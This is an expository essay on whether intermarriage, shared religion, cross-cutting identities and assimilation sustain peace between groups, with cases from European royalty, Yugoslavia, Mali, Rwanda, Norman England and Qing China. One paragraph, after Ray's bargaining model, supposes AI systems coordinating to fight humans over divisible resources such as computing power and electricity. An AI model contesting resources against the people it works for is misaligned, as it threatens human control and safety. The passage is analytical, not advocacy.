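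Family ties can also spread a war. After the Reformation, Catholic and Protestant rulers seldom married into each other's families. By 1618 most royal kinship ran within one religious camp or the other, so family and religious divisions reinforced each other. In 1619, Protestant nobles in Bohemia defied the Habsburgs by offering their crown to Frederick V of the Palatinate, who had weak forces but powerful relatives. His father-in-law was king of England, one brother-in-law ruled Brandenburg, and the king of Denmark was an uncle by marriage. All three countries eventually joined the Thirty Years' War, and the Spanish Habsburgs reluctantly joined to help their Austrian cousins. Erasmus had complained a century earlier that an offended prince could use his relatives to stir up other kingdoms.

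Some rulers fought their relatives anyway. Erasmus's example was James IV of Scotland, who invaded England while his wife, Henry VIII's sister, was still alive. In the online appendix to their paper, Benzell and Cooke record a war in 1608 between two Habsburgs, Rudolf II and Matthias.

The best-known case is 1914, when war broke out between countries whose monarchs were related. In the 1910s, more than 95 per cent of pairs of European monarchs had a living family tie, compared with 11 per cent in the 1580s. George V of Britain and Wilhelm II of Germany were grandsons of Queen Victoria, and Nicholas II of Russia had married one of her granddaughters. In the last days of peace, Wilhelm and Nicholas tried to stop the war by exchanging telegrams signed "Willy" and "Nicky". When Wilhelm signed the order to mobilise, he said his grandmother would never have allowed it.

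One war can't refute a claim about probabilities, and Victoria's death in 1901 is the kind of loss that Benzell and Cooke associate with a greater risk of war. By 1914 George V had little power over war and peace, but Wilhelm and Nicholas still had a great deal, and they used their family connection as the theory predicts. It was not enough to overcome alliances, mobilisation timetables and years of mutual distrust. An effect of a few percentage points a year is compatible with a failure on that scale, which is a reason not to rest a settlement on family ties alone.

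### What Yugoslavia's marriage registers show

Most people who have married across a group boundary were not rulers, and the usual test case for their marriages is Yugoslavia, a federation of six republics that broke up in a series of wars from 1991. Its communist government claimed that the country's peoples were growing closer, and foreign journalists covering the first fighting wrote at length about mixed couples. If such marriages really were common and becoming more so, the wars would be strong evidence that intermarriage does not keep the peace.

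Botev (1994), in *Where East Meets West*, checked this using official marriage registers, which recorded the ethnic group of each bride and groom. The analysis covers nearly 1.9 million marriages in four three-year periods between 1962 and 1989. It starts in 1962 because earlier statistics classified people too inconsistently, particularly the Slavic Muslims now known as Bosniaks, whom officials had counted as Serbs, Croats or "undeclared".

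The share of marriages that were mixed barely changed, from 12.7 per cent in the early 1960s to 13.0 per cent in the late 1980s. It varied much more between regions than over time. The table gives Botev's percentages for each republic and for the two provinces of Serbia, along with any ground fighting that followed there.

| Region | Mixed marriages, 1962–64 | Mixed marriages, 1987–89 | Ground fighting, 1991–2001 |
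|---|---|---|---|
| Vojvodina (province of Serbia) | 22.5% | 28.4% | None |
| Croatia | 15.8% | 17.4% | 1991–95 |
| Montenegro | 17.9% | 13.1% | None |
| Slovenia | 7.7% | 13.0% | Ten days in 1991 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 11.4% | 11.9% | 1992–95 |
| Serbia without its provinces | 8.5% | 10.4% | Insurgency in the far south, 1999–2001 |
| Macedonia | 13.5% | 7.8% | Several months in 2001 |
| Kosovo (province of Serbia) | 9.4% | 4.7% | 1998–99 |

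The top and bottom rows fit the theory well. Vojvodina had the most mixed marriages and stayed out of the ground war, and Kosovo had the fewest and suffered badly. The rows between them do not fit. Croatia had the second-highest rate and a war lasting four years, while Macedonia had the second-lowest and left the federation peacefully.

These percentages are hard to compare, though, because they depend on the size of the groups. Members of a small minority have few possible partners within their group, so they will often marry outside it whatever their preferences. Botev therefore also calculated how much more often people married within their own group than they would have if paired at random. Across the republics and provinces, the figure ranged from 2 to 8.5 times for Serbs and from 60 to 269 times for Albanians.

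In Bosnia, Muslims married each other about 7 times as often as chance would predict, Serbs 8 times and Croats 17 times. A rough calculation from the 1981 census suggests that about two thirds of marriages there would have been mixed if people had ignored ethnicity, but only 12 per cent were. Vojvodina also looks less exceptional when its marriages are compared with chance. It had a dozen or more small groups, and most were no more inclined to marry outside their group than they were elsewhere.

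Botev concluded that Yugoslavia had never been fully integrated and that its collapse was therefore no mystery. If so, the wars do not count against the theory, because there were too few ties to test it.

Marriages between Serbs and other groups are a closer test, since Serbian forces took part in most of the wars. In the 1981 census, about one married Montenegrin in seven had a Serbian spouse, compared with one Muslim in 90 and one Albanian in 250. Montenegro stayed in a federation with Serbia in 1992, while Muslims and Albanians fought Serbian forces. Croats fit this pattern less well. Only about 4 per cent of them had a Serbian spouse, partly because Croats were a large group with plenty of partners of their own. But Botev found that Croats in Croatia married Serbs more readily than the cultural distance between the two peoples would suggest, and the two groups still fought. In a survey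 in the late 1980s, before the wars, secondary school pupils from each group described the other as perfidious.

Even a low rate of intermarriage can give a large part of a population relatives in the other group, so one marriage in eight may not be a small number. The share of weddings that are mixed is a sensible measure of how far two groups have merged, but whether relatives give people a stake in peace depends on how many people have one in the other group. In 1981, 8.6 per cent of existing Yugoslav couples were mixed. If these couples had been spread evenly through the population, a person with ten married couples among their close relatives would have had about a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one mixed couple among them. The true figure was probably lower because mixed couples were not spread evenly, and Botev notes signs that they were more common in large cities such as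 Sarajevo.

The registers also missed some mixing because they allowed each person only one ethnicity. If the daughter of a Serb and a Croat registered as a Croat and married a Croat, her marriage counted as unmixed, although half her family was Serbian. Some people of mixed descent avoided the choice by declaring themselves "Yugoslav". Botev left this category out because its membership kept changing and included many people who were not of mixed descent. The category grew from 1.7 per cent of the population in 1961 to 5.4 per cent in 1981.

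Labels could also have the opposite effect and inflate the number of mixed marriages. Botev describes five brothers in Macedonia. Two called themselves Macedonians, two Bulgarians, and one a Serb or a Yugoslav depending on the occasion. If all five had married Macedonian women from their own village, the registers would have shown three mixed marriages. Botev thought such cases were too rare to affect the totals.

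### A cause of peace or a sign of it?

Even a perfect correlation between intermarriage and peace in Yugoslavia would not show that marriages prevented fighting, because people who intermarried also had other ties that could have kept the peace, as among the Nuer. In Kosovo, relations between the groups also seem to have affected the marriage rate. The share of mixed marriages there halved over the decades when Albanian demands for self-rule and Serbian resentment both grew. Part of the decline was because Albanians rose from 67 to 77 per cent of Kosovo's population between 1961 and 1981, which left fewer people of other groups to marry.

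To tell whether intermarriage causes peace or is only a sign of it, one would need groups that mixed for reasons unrelated to how they already felt about each other. Indonesia came close to this in the 1980s, when its government moved about two million people from the crowded inner islands to hundreds of new settlements elsewhere. The ethnic mix differed greatly from one settlement to the next. Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues compared the settlements decades later in *Unity in Diversity?* (2019).

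Where settlers came from many small groups, people intermarried more, spoke the national language at home more often and gave their children less distinctively ethnic names. Where they came from a few large groups, people were more attached to their own group and intermarried less, and there was more ethnic conflict.

This is better evidence than the Yugoslav registers, because the settlers did not sort themselves into friendly and unfriendly villages. But living together seems to have produced both the marriages and the calm, so the evidence does not show that the marriages produced the calm. Contact also did the least good where there were two large groups, which is a warning for anyone hoping to settle a conflict between two such groups.

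Gardner's comparison of countries is a loose modern counterpart to Gluckman's proposal to look at peoples who marry within their own vengeance group. Gardner found that civil wars broke out more often in countries where more people marry cousins or other close relatives, as Gluckman's theory would predict. But Gardner uses cousin marriage as a marker of politics organised around powerful families, and thinks that feuds between those families turn into civil war. A province or country may also have both cousin marriage and civil war for the same reason, such as a weak state that leaves people with only their relatives to rely on.

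The royal deaths are therefore still the best evidence that marriage itself can prevent war, but they come from an unusual group. Royal marriages connected rulers, the people whose agreement mattered most. A few hundred such people could sustain a continent's diplomacy, and historians can trace what happened when one of them died. There is no comparable evidence for farmers and factory workers, and it would be unsafe to assume that a thousand of their marriages would do as much to prevent war as one royal marriage.

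### When war reached mixed families

A Serb with a Croatian wife had at least as much reason to want peace in 1991 as Wilhelm II had in 1914, but he had less power to keep it. Party leaders, generals and paramilitary commanders made the decisions that led to war. Having family on both sides gave a person no special say in those decisions, whereas Nuer kinsmen had at least had a right to speak.

Once fighting began, the same marriages that might have restrained people from violence made them vulnerable to both sides. Botev quotes an American newspaper headline from August 1991 that described Yugoslavia as a place "Where Spouses Can Wind Up in Opposing Armed Camps". Armies that conscript by territory or ethnicity draft people regardless of whom they have married. Front lines drawn between ethnic groups also left few places where couples could stay neutral.

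Mobilisation changed what a mixed marriage meant. In peacetime a couple could belong to two communities at once, and many of their neighbours would have found this unremarkable. In wartime each community wanted to know which side a person was on, and having a relative on the other side became grounds for suspicion. The tie was weakest when, according to the theory, it was most needed to keep the peace. Royal ties had a similar weakness, since Wilhelm came to feel that his cousins had betrayed him, but a monarch could at least telegraph the person on the other side who was able to stop the war.

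Peace did not restore the old position either. The constitution in the 1995 Dayton peace agreement reserved the three seats in Bosnia's presidency for one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. This guaranteed each people a share of power, which may have been necessary to end the war. It also meant that the child of a Bosniak and a Serb could stand for the presidency only by declaring as one or the other.

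## Do shared religion and overlapping identities hold a settlement together?

A common religion can join whole peoples, whereas a marriage joins two families. It gives them shared priests and festivals, and an oath may count for more if both sides fear the same God. One well-documented example is the peace of 878 between Alfred, king of Wessex in southern England, and Guthrum, leader of a Danish army that had overrun much of the country.

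Alfred had already made peace with this army twice. According to the *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle*, a year-by-year history compiled during his reign, the Danes gave hostages in 876 and swore on their own sacred ring to leave Wessex, then slipped away by night to Exeter. They gave more hostages and swore more oaths there in 877. In January 878 they attacked again and drove Alfred into the Somerset marshes.

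That May, Alfred defeated Guthrum at Edington and besieged the survivors for two weeks. This time the terms included baptism. Guthrum came to Alfred with about thirty leading men, took the Christian name Athelstan and stayed for twelve nights. Alfred stood as his godfather, so the Church regarded the two men as kin.

The Danes left Wessex and in 880 settled in East Anglia. A written treaty, usually dated to the later 880s, drew a border along the rivers Thames and Lea and set equal compensation for killing an Englishman or a Dane of similar rank. It also provided for hostages when people crossed the border to trade, so the two kings did not rely on shared religion alone.

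Guthrum never again tried to conquer Wessex, but the peace did not always hold. In 885, when a new Viking army landed in Kent, the East Anglian Danes broke their agreement and Alfred sent a fleet against them. A few years after Guthrum died in 890, the Danes of East Anglia joined another invasion despite new oaths and hostages.

It is hard to say how much the baptism contributed, because the earlier oaths had not followed a defeat like Edington, and East Anglia gave Guthrum's men farms they could lose. The effect of godparenthood is clearer in 893, when the English captured the wife and two sons of Hastein, another Viking leader. Alfred was godfather to one of the boys, and Alfred's son-in-law was godfather to the other. Alfred took this tie seriously enough to send the family back, giving up three valuable hostages, but Hastein went on raiding.

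Christianity took root among the Danish settlers. By the mid-890s, mints in East Anglia were striking coins in honour of St Edmund, the local king whom the Danes had killed in 869. But sharing a religion did not protect Danish rule, and Alfred's son Edward conquered East Anglia in 917.

### Counting how far religion and ethnicity cross

To find out whether such ties usually help, political scientists have compared whole countries. Fearon and Laitin (2003) found that countries with more ethnic or religious groups were no more likely to suffer serious civil violence than less diverse countries with similar income per person. Selway argued that researchers had looked at one cleavage at a time, when what matters is how the cleavages overlap.

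Selway's measure of cross-cutting, introduced earlier with the society of 100 people, runs from 0 to 1. Switzerland scored 0.704, based on a 1996 survey of 1,088 people. In that survey, 59 per cent of French speakers and 40 per cent of German speakers were Catholic, so both language groups had many members in each of the two main churches. But 185 of the 188 Italian speakers were Catholic, which helped to lower the score.

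Eastern Europe has the lowest regional average score, 0.61, because the line between Catholic and Orthodox Christianity runs through it and often separates ethnic groups. Latin America has the highest, which Selway attributes to the strength of Catholicism across the region. A high score can therefore mean that ethnic groups share a religion, rather than that religion divides loyalties within them.

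In *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset* (2010), Selway tested whether how much ethnicity and religion cut across each other helps predict where civil wars begin. It did when combined with ethnic fractionalisation, the chance that two people picked at random belong to different ethnic groups. This makes sense, since in a country where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, the religion of the few others can hardly matter.

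Gubler and Selway (2012) found a stronger result in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, which considered class and region as well as religion. Across just over 100 countries, civil war was on average nearly twelve times less likely to break out where all three cut across ethnicity. For example, if a divided society had a 2 per cent chance of a new civil war each year, it would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one in fifty years. At a twelfth of that annual risk, the chance over fifty years would be 8 per cent.

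Gubler and Selway's explanation concerns the difficulty of raising a rebel army. If an ethnic group has rich and poor members, lives in every region and worships in several churches, fewer of its members will care about a nationalist cause. A rebel leader will also find it harder to pressure those who refuse to join, and news will travel less easily within the group. This mechanism differs from Gluckman's, in which Nuer in-laws argued for compromise, because the potential rebels may never form a group that could make decisions.

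### Does mixing bring peace, or peace mixing?

The main problem with these findings is that war itself can separate people. Greek and Turkish Cypriots lived all over Cyprus until the fighting of the 1960s and 1970s, which left most Greek Cypriots in the south and most Turkish Cypriots in the north. A survey in 2000 would have found that ethnicity and region coincided almost perfectly, and a researcher who used it to explain the war would have mistaken an effect of the war for its cause.

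The timing of the data makes this a serious worry. Selway's test of ethnicity and religion used wars from 1946 to 2001, but the dated surveys behind the scores were taken between 1983 and 2005, so many countries were surveyed after their wars. Selway replies that scores barely changed in most countries with more than one survey. That is fairly reassuring about religion, which people seldom change, but less so about region and class, because wars drive people from their homes and ruin some groups more than others.

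The surveys also missed many countries that had been at war. Selway counts 61 countries where at least one civil or ethnic war began between 1946 and 2008, and the fuller version of the dataset covers only 37 of them, compared with roughly four in five of the rest. If the missing countries had a good deal of mixing before their wars, the twelvefold figure is too high.

Religion may also account for only a small part of that figure, since Gubler and Selway combined it with class and region. The evidence is firmest for class. *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict* (Selway, 2017) reviews about fifty statistical studies. Every study that compared countries linked economic or political inequality between groups to the outbreak of civil war. The findings on riots and communal violence conflicted, sometimes within the same country. Ties that make it hard to raise an army may do little to prevent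 a riot, which doesn't need a nationwide organisation.

Cross-cutting ties may also change who fights whom. In *Ethnicity, class, and civil war*, Siroky and Hechter (2016) used data on more than 100 countries and found that ethnic conflict was more likely where ethnic groups were unequal to one another but fairly equal within. Where each group had its own rich and poor, conflict was more likely to follow class lines, though these societies may be no more peaceful overall.

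### Joking cousins in Mali

An experiment avoids the problem of cause and effect because the researcher decides who has the tie. *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting* (Dunning and Harrison, 2010) reports an experiment in Mali, a West African country with many ethnic groups whose political parties do not form along ethnic lines. Dunning and Harrison suspected that part of the reason was cousinage, a customary bond between people with certain surnames. A Keita and a Coulibaly meeting for the first time may trade standard insults as if they were old friends. Keitas belong to the Malinké ethnic group and Coulibalys to the Bambara, so the bond crosses an ethnic boundary.

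Dunning (2008) describes the design in *Natural and Field Experiments*. People in Bamako, the capital, watched a video of an actor giving a typical campaign speech, then rated the speech and the candidate. The researchers varied only the candidate's surname, which in Mali usually reveals both ethnicity and cousinage. They assigned each viewer at random to one of six versions. For a viewer named Keita, the versions could be as follows.

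| Candidate's surname | Same ethnic group as the viewer? | Joking cousin? |
|---|---|---|
| Konaté | Yes | Yes |
| Diané | Yes | No |
| Coulibaly | No | Yes |
| Diallo | No | No |
| Keita | Yes | Same surname |
| None given | Unknown | Unknown |

Comparing the ratings of Coulibaly and Diallo shows the effect of cousinage when the candidate is from another ethnic group, and comparing Diané with Diallo shows the effect of shared ethnicity without cousinage.

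Dunning and Harrison's main difficulty was establishing who counted as whose cousin. They compiled a list of more than 200 surnames and tested it on 216 people. Given only a surname, participants identified the candidate's ethnic group correctly 75 per cent of the time, but they were more often wrong about cousinage. Malians disagree about some pairs of names, so the researchers used only pairs that nearly everyone recognised in the main experiment. Their results therefore apply to the clearest cases of the bond.

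In the working-paper version of their study, Dunning and Harrison (2009) report that a shared ethnicity and a cousinage bond each made a politician's promises more credible, and that neither became the dominant basis for choosing a candidate. A politician can therefore win trust well beyond one ethnic group, and has less reason to campaign as its champion. This is good evidence that the cousinage bond affects what people think of a stranger, but rating a politician after a short video is very different from deciding whether to fight.

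Lucie Letrouit and Harris Selod measured this trust in a separate survey of more than a thousand people in and around Bamako. They asked about imaginary sales of land without formal title, where a common danger is that the seller has already sold the plot to someone else. They report in the World Bank's *Joking about land?* that about 75 per cent thought it risky to buy from someone who was not a cousin. The figure was 7 percentage points lower when the seller was a cousin.

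In the same survey, respondents who imagined selling a risky plot themselves became 11 percentage points more likely to prefer a buyer who was not a cousin. Cousinage therefore protected some buyers partly by shifting the danger to others.

Mali's recent history shows the limits of such a bond. Tuareg separatists in the north rebelled in January 2012, and soldiers overthrew the elected president in March. Islamist groups then took the main northern towns from the separatists and held them until French troops intervened in 2013. The war later spread to central Mali. In March 2019 gunmen killed more than 150 Fulani villagers at Ogossagou, and survivors blamed a militia of Dogon hunters.

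Cousinage is strongest in the lands of the medieval Mali Empire and in places where people from those lands later settled. Much of the far north lay outside these areas, so the Tuareg rebels probably had fewer such ties to politicians in the south. This doesn't explain the conflict in central Mali, which was part of the empire. There, herders and farmers were competing for land and water, and the state had largely withdrawn. A joking cousin could vouch for a seller or a candidate but could not protect a village, so people turned to armed groups from their own community.

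A common religion did not prevent the war either. More than nine in ten Malians are Muslim, including the Tuareg, but the Islamists who took Timbuktu in 2012 smashed the tombs of local Muslim saints because they considered the shrines idolatrous. In May 2025 the survey network Afrobarometer reported that Malians still placed their national identity above their ethnic ties, which can happen during a war when most people have no say in it.

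### When more dividing lines make peace harder

Cousinage gave Malians another way to sort one another. In *Multiple Threats to Peace*, the economist Ray (2010) shows how such extra dividing lines could make a settlement impossible, though the ones discussed so far have appeared helpful or harmless. In Ray's model, everyone has full information and society can bind itself to any payment it promises, so the commitment problem does not arise. A settlement can still fail because each dividing line creates new groups that might fight for a larger share.

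Suppose 100 people share oil money worth 100, and any region may fight the rest of the country for all of it. Three regions have 20 people each and the fourth has 40. If a region of 20 fights, each member stands to gain four times as much as each of the 80 opponents, because fewer people would share the prize. If the cost of effort rises with its square, each member fights twice as hard as each opponent. The region then wins one time in three, although it has only a fifth of the people. Its expected winnings are 33.3 and its effort costs the equivalent of 11.1, so it will accept no less than the difference, 22.2, in peacetime.

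By the same reasoning, the region of 40 will accept no less than 32.6. The four regions' minimums add up to 99.2, so a peaceful division is just possible. If each region had its own church, religion would add no demands.

Suppose instead that there are five churches, each with 20 members spread across all the regions. Religion then cuts across region, as theorists since Simmel have recommended. But if any church can also fight for the oil money, each will want 22.2. Everyone belongs to one of the five churches, which together want 111. There is only 100 to share, so no division can satisfy them all.

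The result holds only if fighting destroys little of the money and people can divide the prize. If fighting destroyed more than a tenth of the money, every church would do better with an equal share.

Conflict over a public good is different because each member of the winning side enjoys the victory in full, however many others do too. If the churches were fighting over which would become the official church, a small church would have no special reason to fight hard. It would win only one time in five if its opponents were equally united. After subtracting the effort involved, fighting would be worth 12 per cent of the value of outright victory to each member, while an equal share of the benefits of peace would be worth at least 20 per cent. Ray shows that in such cases a peaceful arrangement always exists, however many divisions cut across the society, if money can compensate those who do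 not get their way.

Compensation often can't secure peace. Ray asks what price a Muslim might accept for the conversion of India into a Hindu state, and doubts that any reasonable price exists. The model therefore predicts lasting conflict over both divisible wealth, such as oil, and public goods that nobody can price, such as religious supremacy. Peace should be easiest to secure with compensation when groups disagree about things like schools and clinics. Ray notes that nobody had yet classified real conflicts in enough detail to test this.

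Ray's conclusion seems to contradict Gubler and Selway's, but the two rest on opposite assumptions about how easily groups can organise. Ray assumes that any group can get its members to fight for it. Gubler and Selway argue that a group scattered across regions and classes will struggle to do so, as the five churches might in practice. If they are right, many of the threats in Ray's model would never arise. Their statistics support that view for civil wars, though the doubts about cause and effect remain.

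The disagreement matters for any settlement with AI systems. Computing power and electricity can be divided just as oil money can, and AI systems that could coordinate easily would fit Ray's assumption better than human rebels do. Groups that included both humans and AI systems would then be less certain to help a settlement hold.

### Who decides which identity counts?

Selway's measure gives every cleavage equal weight, and Ray's model takes the list of possible dividing lines as given. Which divisions matter in practice depends on politics. Dunning summarises a study by the political scientist Daniel Posner of the Chewa and the Tumbuka, two peoples who live on both sides of the Zambia–Malawi border. A colonial company drew the border for administrative convenience, and each people has much the same language and customs on either side. In Malawi, Chewas and Tumbukas were more reluctant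 than in Zambia to marry each other or vote for each other's candidates.

Posner attributes the difference to the size of the groups relative to each country. In Zambia, both groups are too small to matter in national elections by themselves, so politicians mobilise them together as easterners. Malawi is a smaller country, where each group is large enough for politicians to court separately. An identity that unites people in one country can go unused in the other because no politician gains by appealing to it.

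In Rwanda, the state made one identity override the rest, even though Hutu and Tutsi had much in common. They spoke the same language, lived on the same hills and belonged to the same clans, and many families had both Hutu and Tutsi members. About nine in ten Rwandans were Christian by the early 1990s, most of them Catholic. Rwanda would probably have scored close to 1 on Selway's measure for religion and region.

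The difference between Hutu and Tutsi was older than colonial rule and had to do with cattle, wealth and closeness to the royal court. A family could occasionally move from one group to the other. In the 1930s Belgian officials registered every Rwandan as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa, a small third group, and issued identity cards showing the label. Children took their father's label. The Belgians reserved most chiefs' posts and places in the best schools for Tutsi. After Hutu politicians took power around independence in 1962, they kept the cards and used them to limit the number of Tutsi in schools and government jobs.

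In April 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda began a genocide that killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. Militiamen at roadblocks demanded identity cards and murdered people whose cards listed them as Tutsi. In the villages they often needed no card, because neighbours knew who was Tutsi. Shared religion offered little protection. Thousands of Tutsi took refuge in churches and died there, and an international tribunal later convicted a Catholic priest, Athanase Seromba, for his part in destroying the church at Nyange with about 1,500 people inside.

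Mixed families fared no better in Rwanda than in Yugoslavia. A woman with a Tutsi father and a Hutu mother might feel she belonged to both groups, but her identity card listed only one, and the man at the roadblock used it to decide how to treat her. Some Hutu husbands saved their Tutsi wives, but militias forced others to prove their loyalty by killing relatives. Tutsi who passed as Hutu did not necessarily have divided loyalties. Robert Kajuga, who led the main militia, reportedly came from a Tutsi family that had obtained Hutu papers.

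The killers also set out to destroy the remaining political ties between Hutu and Tutsi. Among their first victims were Hutu politicians who supported the 1993 power-sharing agreement, including the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana. According to the theory, these politicians' divided loyalties should have restrained their group. Gluckman's Nuer could argue for compromise because their kinsmen had to hear them out, but in Rwanda the extremists controlled the presidential guard, the militias and the most popular radio station, and treated a Hutu who argued for compromise as a traitor.

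After the genocide, Rwanda's new government removed the ethnic label from identity cards and made promoting ethnic division a crime. It has used such laws against critics as well as people who incite hatred. Rwandans now officially share a single national identity, but the state still decides which identities they may safely claim in public.

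## What happens when one group absorbs another?

Rwanda's government tried to abolish the boundary between Hutu and Tutsi by law. Elsewhere, boundaries have faded over several generations, as people changed their language, religion and families until nobody could say who belonged to which group. Assimilation leaves only one group, so the old war cannot restart, whereas cross-cutting ties restrain two groups that both continue to exist. But a group that wants to survive as a distinct people may see little difference between this peace and defeat.

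Sociologists describe three ways a boundary between groups can change. Karim's *Boundaries*, a set of slides for a course at Amherst College, quotes the definitions that Zolberg and Woon published in 1999 and that Alba and Nee later applied to immigration in the United States. In boundary crossing, individuals move to the other side, for example by learning its language or converting to its religion, and the boundary stays where it was. Passing is a form of crossing. In boundary blurring, people can belong to both sides at once, as when a state allows dual nationality. In boundary shifting, the boundary itself moves, so that a whole class of outsiders becomes insiders, or the reverse.

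Blurring comes closest to the divided loyalties that Gluckman described, because the same person has a stake on both sides. Someone who crosses completely has changed sides, unless they keep in touch with the relatives they left behind. Alba, whom Karim also quotes, calls a boundary bright when everyone always knows which side they are on. Such a boundary is unlikely to blur if it affects many areas of life and goes with large differences in status and power, as it does at the start of most conquests.

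### Normans and English

William of Normandy conquered England in 1066. Just over a century later, Richard FitzNigel, a senior treasury official, wrote that among free people one could hardly tell who was English and who was Norman. The introduction to Fordham's online translation of his work, *The Dialogue concerning the Exchequer*, dates it to either the winter of 1178–79 or some time after 1181. On either date, the change had taken about four generations.

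Richard made the remark while explaining a fine. In the early years English people had ambushed Normans in woods and lonely places, and savage reprisals had not stopped them. The authorities therefore made a district pay £36 or £44 in silver if someone secretly killed a Norman there and nobody handed over the killer. The district paid nothing if the victim was English. By Richard's time the two peoples had intermarried so much that officials imposed the fine for almost any secret killing, unless the victim was clearly a serf.

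Richard worked for the treasury that received the fines, and it gained whenever officials treated an unidentified body as Norman. His remark also left out the serfs, who made up a large part of the rural population. Their lords could sell them, and they could not leave without permission. Nearly all of them were of English descent, so the old division between Normans and English partly survived as a division between free and unfree people.

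Before the English and Normans merged, the English had lost most of what the two peoples might have fought over. Baxter and Lewis describe the Conquest as the most comprehensive takeover by a new elite in England's recorded history in *Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society 1066–1086*. By 1086, only two Englishmen, Thurkill of Arden and Colswein of Lincoln, still held great estates directly from the king.

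Richard had heard from English people how this happened. Those who fought William and survived lost their lands, and so did the heirs of those who died. Others could earn land by serving a new lord, but at first the lord could take it back at will. When they complained that they would have to go abroad, the king secured their right to whatever they had obtained by agreement with their lords. They still could not claim anything by inheritance from before the Conquest. Richard admired this arrangement because it gave the English good reason to please their new masters.

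The Normans ended large-scale English resistance by force in the 1070s, a hundred years before Richard wrote. Assimilation came afterwards, and it probably removed a division along which people might have fought again. When William's grandchildren Stephen and Matilda fought a civil war over the crown in the 1130s and 1140s, their supporters did not divide into Normans and English.

### Dinka who became Nuer

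The Nuer absorbed many individual Dinka, but not the Dinka people as a whole. In the nineteenth century the Nuer expanded eastwards into Dinka land. *Tribal Boundaries and Border Wars* (Johnson 1982) traces what followed, using colonial records and interviews with both peoples. The conquest was violent, but afterwards individual Dinka joined Nuer communities and took part in their social and political life. Evans-Pritchard thought that people of Dinka descent made up at least half of most Nuer tribes.

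Many of these people still had relatives in the group they had left. These ties brought some Nuer communities closer to neighbouring Dinka than to distant Nuer. Johnson found that the ties kept hostilities from spreading and that Nuer raiders became more selective about which Dinka they attacked. By the end of the century, several religious leaders were deliberately building a joint community.

The Anglo-Egyptian government then tried to put the Nuer and Dinka into separate administrative units, and tension between some neighbouring settlements rose. This may be evidence that the ties had been keeping the peace, but officials were also causing trouble in other ways. In 1915 the governor of one province complained that officials in the next had driven a Nuer leader to raid by seizing his cattle. The policy eventually failed because the two peoples had too many connections. Evans-Pritchard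 gathered his material in the early 1930s, while the policy was in force, and Johnson argues that this distorted his account, which presents the Nuer and Dinka as constant opponents.

Partial absorption of this kind may do more to support a settlement between two groups than complete absorption. The Dinka who stayed outside kept their own communities and also had kin among the stronger Nuer. These ties did not guarantee lasting peace, as the fighting after 1991 showed.

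### Why the Manchus restricted marriage

Unlike the Normans, who let their boundary fade, the Manchu rulers of China's Qing dynasty (1644–1912) maintained theirs for more than two centuries. The Manchus came from the north-east and organised their followers into the Eight Banners, a hereditary military class that also included Mongols and some Han, the Chinese majority. Banner people made up about 1 per cent of the population. The law classed the rest as civilians, and nearly all of them were Han.

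The Manchus knew that other conquerors of China had faced the same problem. According to edX's *Manchu identity*, a university lecture, they had the histories of three earlier conquest dynasties translated to learn from their mistakes. They also had privileges to protect. According to Rhoads's *Manchus and Han* (2000), banner people held about half of the top posts in the capital, lived largely off state stipends paid to banner soldiers, and received lighter punishments than civilians for the same crimes. In the terms of Caselli and Coleman's model, limits on marriage kept each insider's share large by making passing harder.

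The rule on marriage changed several times. *Interethnic marriage in Northeast China, 1866–1913* (Chen, Campbell and Dong, 2018) summarises its history up to 1865, and *Manchus and Han* covers its end in 1902.

| Period | Policy on marriage between banner people and Han civilians |
|---|---|
| Soon after 1644 | The court encouraged it to reduce tension, then quietly dropped the policy |
| Early decades | The court banned it, mainly to stop Manchu women marrying Han men |
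| From the reign of Kangxi (1661–1722) | Banner men could marry Han women under certain conditions, which became common between 1736 and 1795 |
| 1796–1820 | The court revived the ban |
| 1865 | The court relaxed the ban, and banner daughters could marry Han men except in Beijing |
| 1902 | The court allowed all such marriages |

Historians disagree about how strict the ban was. Rhoads notes that it did not appear as such in the Qing legal code, but that successive rulers declared it imperial policy. He quotes the historian Ding Yizhuang's judgement that it was "extraordinarily severe". Qiu Tang argues in *Marriage Prohibition between Banner People and People out of the Eight Banners* that there was never a universal ban on these marriages, and that people at every level, including emperors, entered into them.

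Much of this disagreement may come from looking at different places and different sexes. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that banner men in the northern city of Xi'an avoided marrying civilians for more than 200 years, while those in Hangzhou often married them. Banner women rarely married Han civilians.

Manchus and Han inside the banners were free to marry each other. Chen and colleagues studied banner families in Shuangcheng, a farming settlement in the north-east where about a third of the men were Han. Between 1866 and 1913, at least 21 per cent of Han husbands there had a wife whose surname suggested she came from a non-Han family. Such marriages rose from 54 to 69 per cent of the number expected if people had ignored ethnicity. This suggests that the legal division between banner people and civilians did more to keep Manchus and Han apart elsewhere than any dislike between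 them.

Some people crossed even the legal division between banner people and civilians. *Ethnic Boundaries and Identity Fluidity of Bannermen and Civilians* (Qiu Yuanyuan, 2024) describes civilians near Beijing who became banner people to acquire land, and banner people who became civilians to improve their chances of promotion in the civil service.

The court allowed all marriages between Manchus and Han in 1902, but little changed at first. Revolutionaries still cited the marriage ban and the separate Manchu quarters as signs that the Manchus kept themselves apart from the Han. In 1907, a wedding between the daughter of a senior Manchu minister and the grandson of a famous Han statesman was unusual enough to make the newspapers. When revolution broke out in 1911, rebels in Xi'an killed thousands of people in the Manchu quarter. The separation that had preserved the Manchus as a ruling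 group made them easy to find once they lost power.

### German Jews and the limits of passing

German Jews had no privileges to defend and many reasons to assimilate. They gained full legal equality across Germany in 1871, and about 100,000 of them served in the First World War. By the late 1920s, roughly a quarter of the Jewish men who married, and about a sixth of the women, married non-Jews. The boundary had blurred for many German Jews, and some families had crossed it and been Christian for two or three generations.

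In September 1935 the Nazi government's Nuremberg Laws took full citizenship away from Jews and banned marriage and sexual relations between them and people "of German or related blood". A regulation that November defined anyone with three or four Jewish grandparents as a Jew, whatever their own religion. A person with two Jewish grandparents also counted if they belonged to a Jewish congregation or had married a Jew. Most other people with one or two Jewish grandparents fell into a separate category of "mixed" descent and had fewer rights than other Germans.

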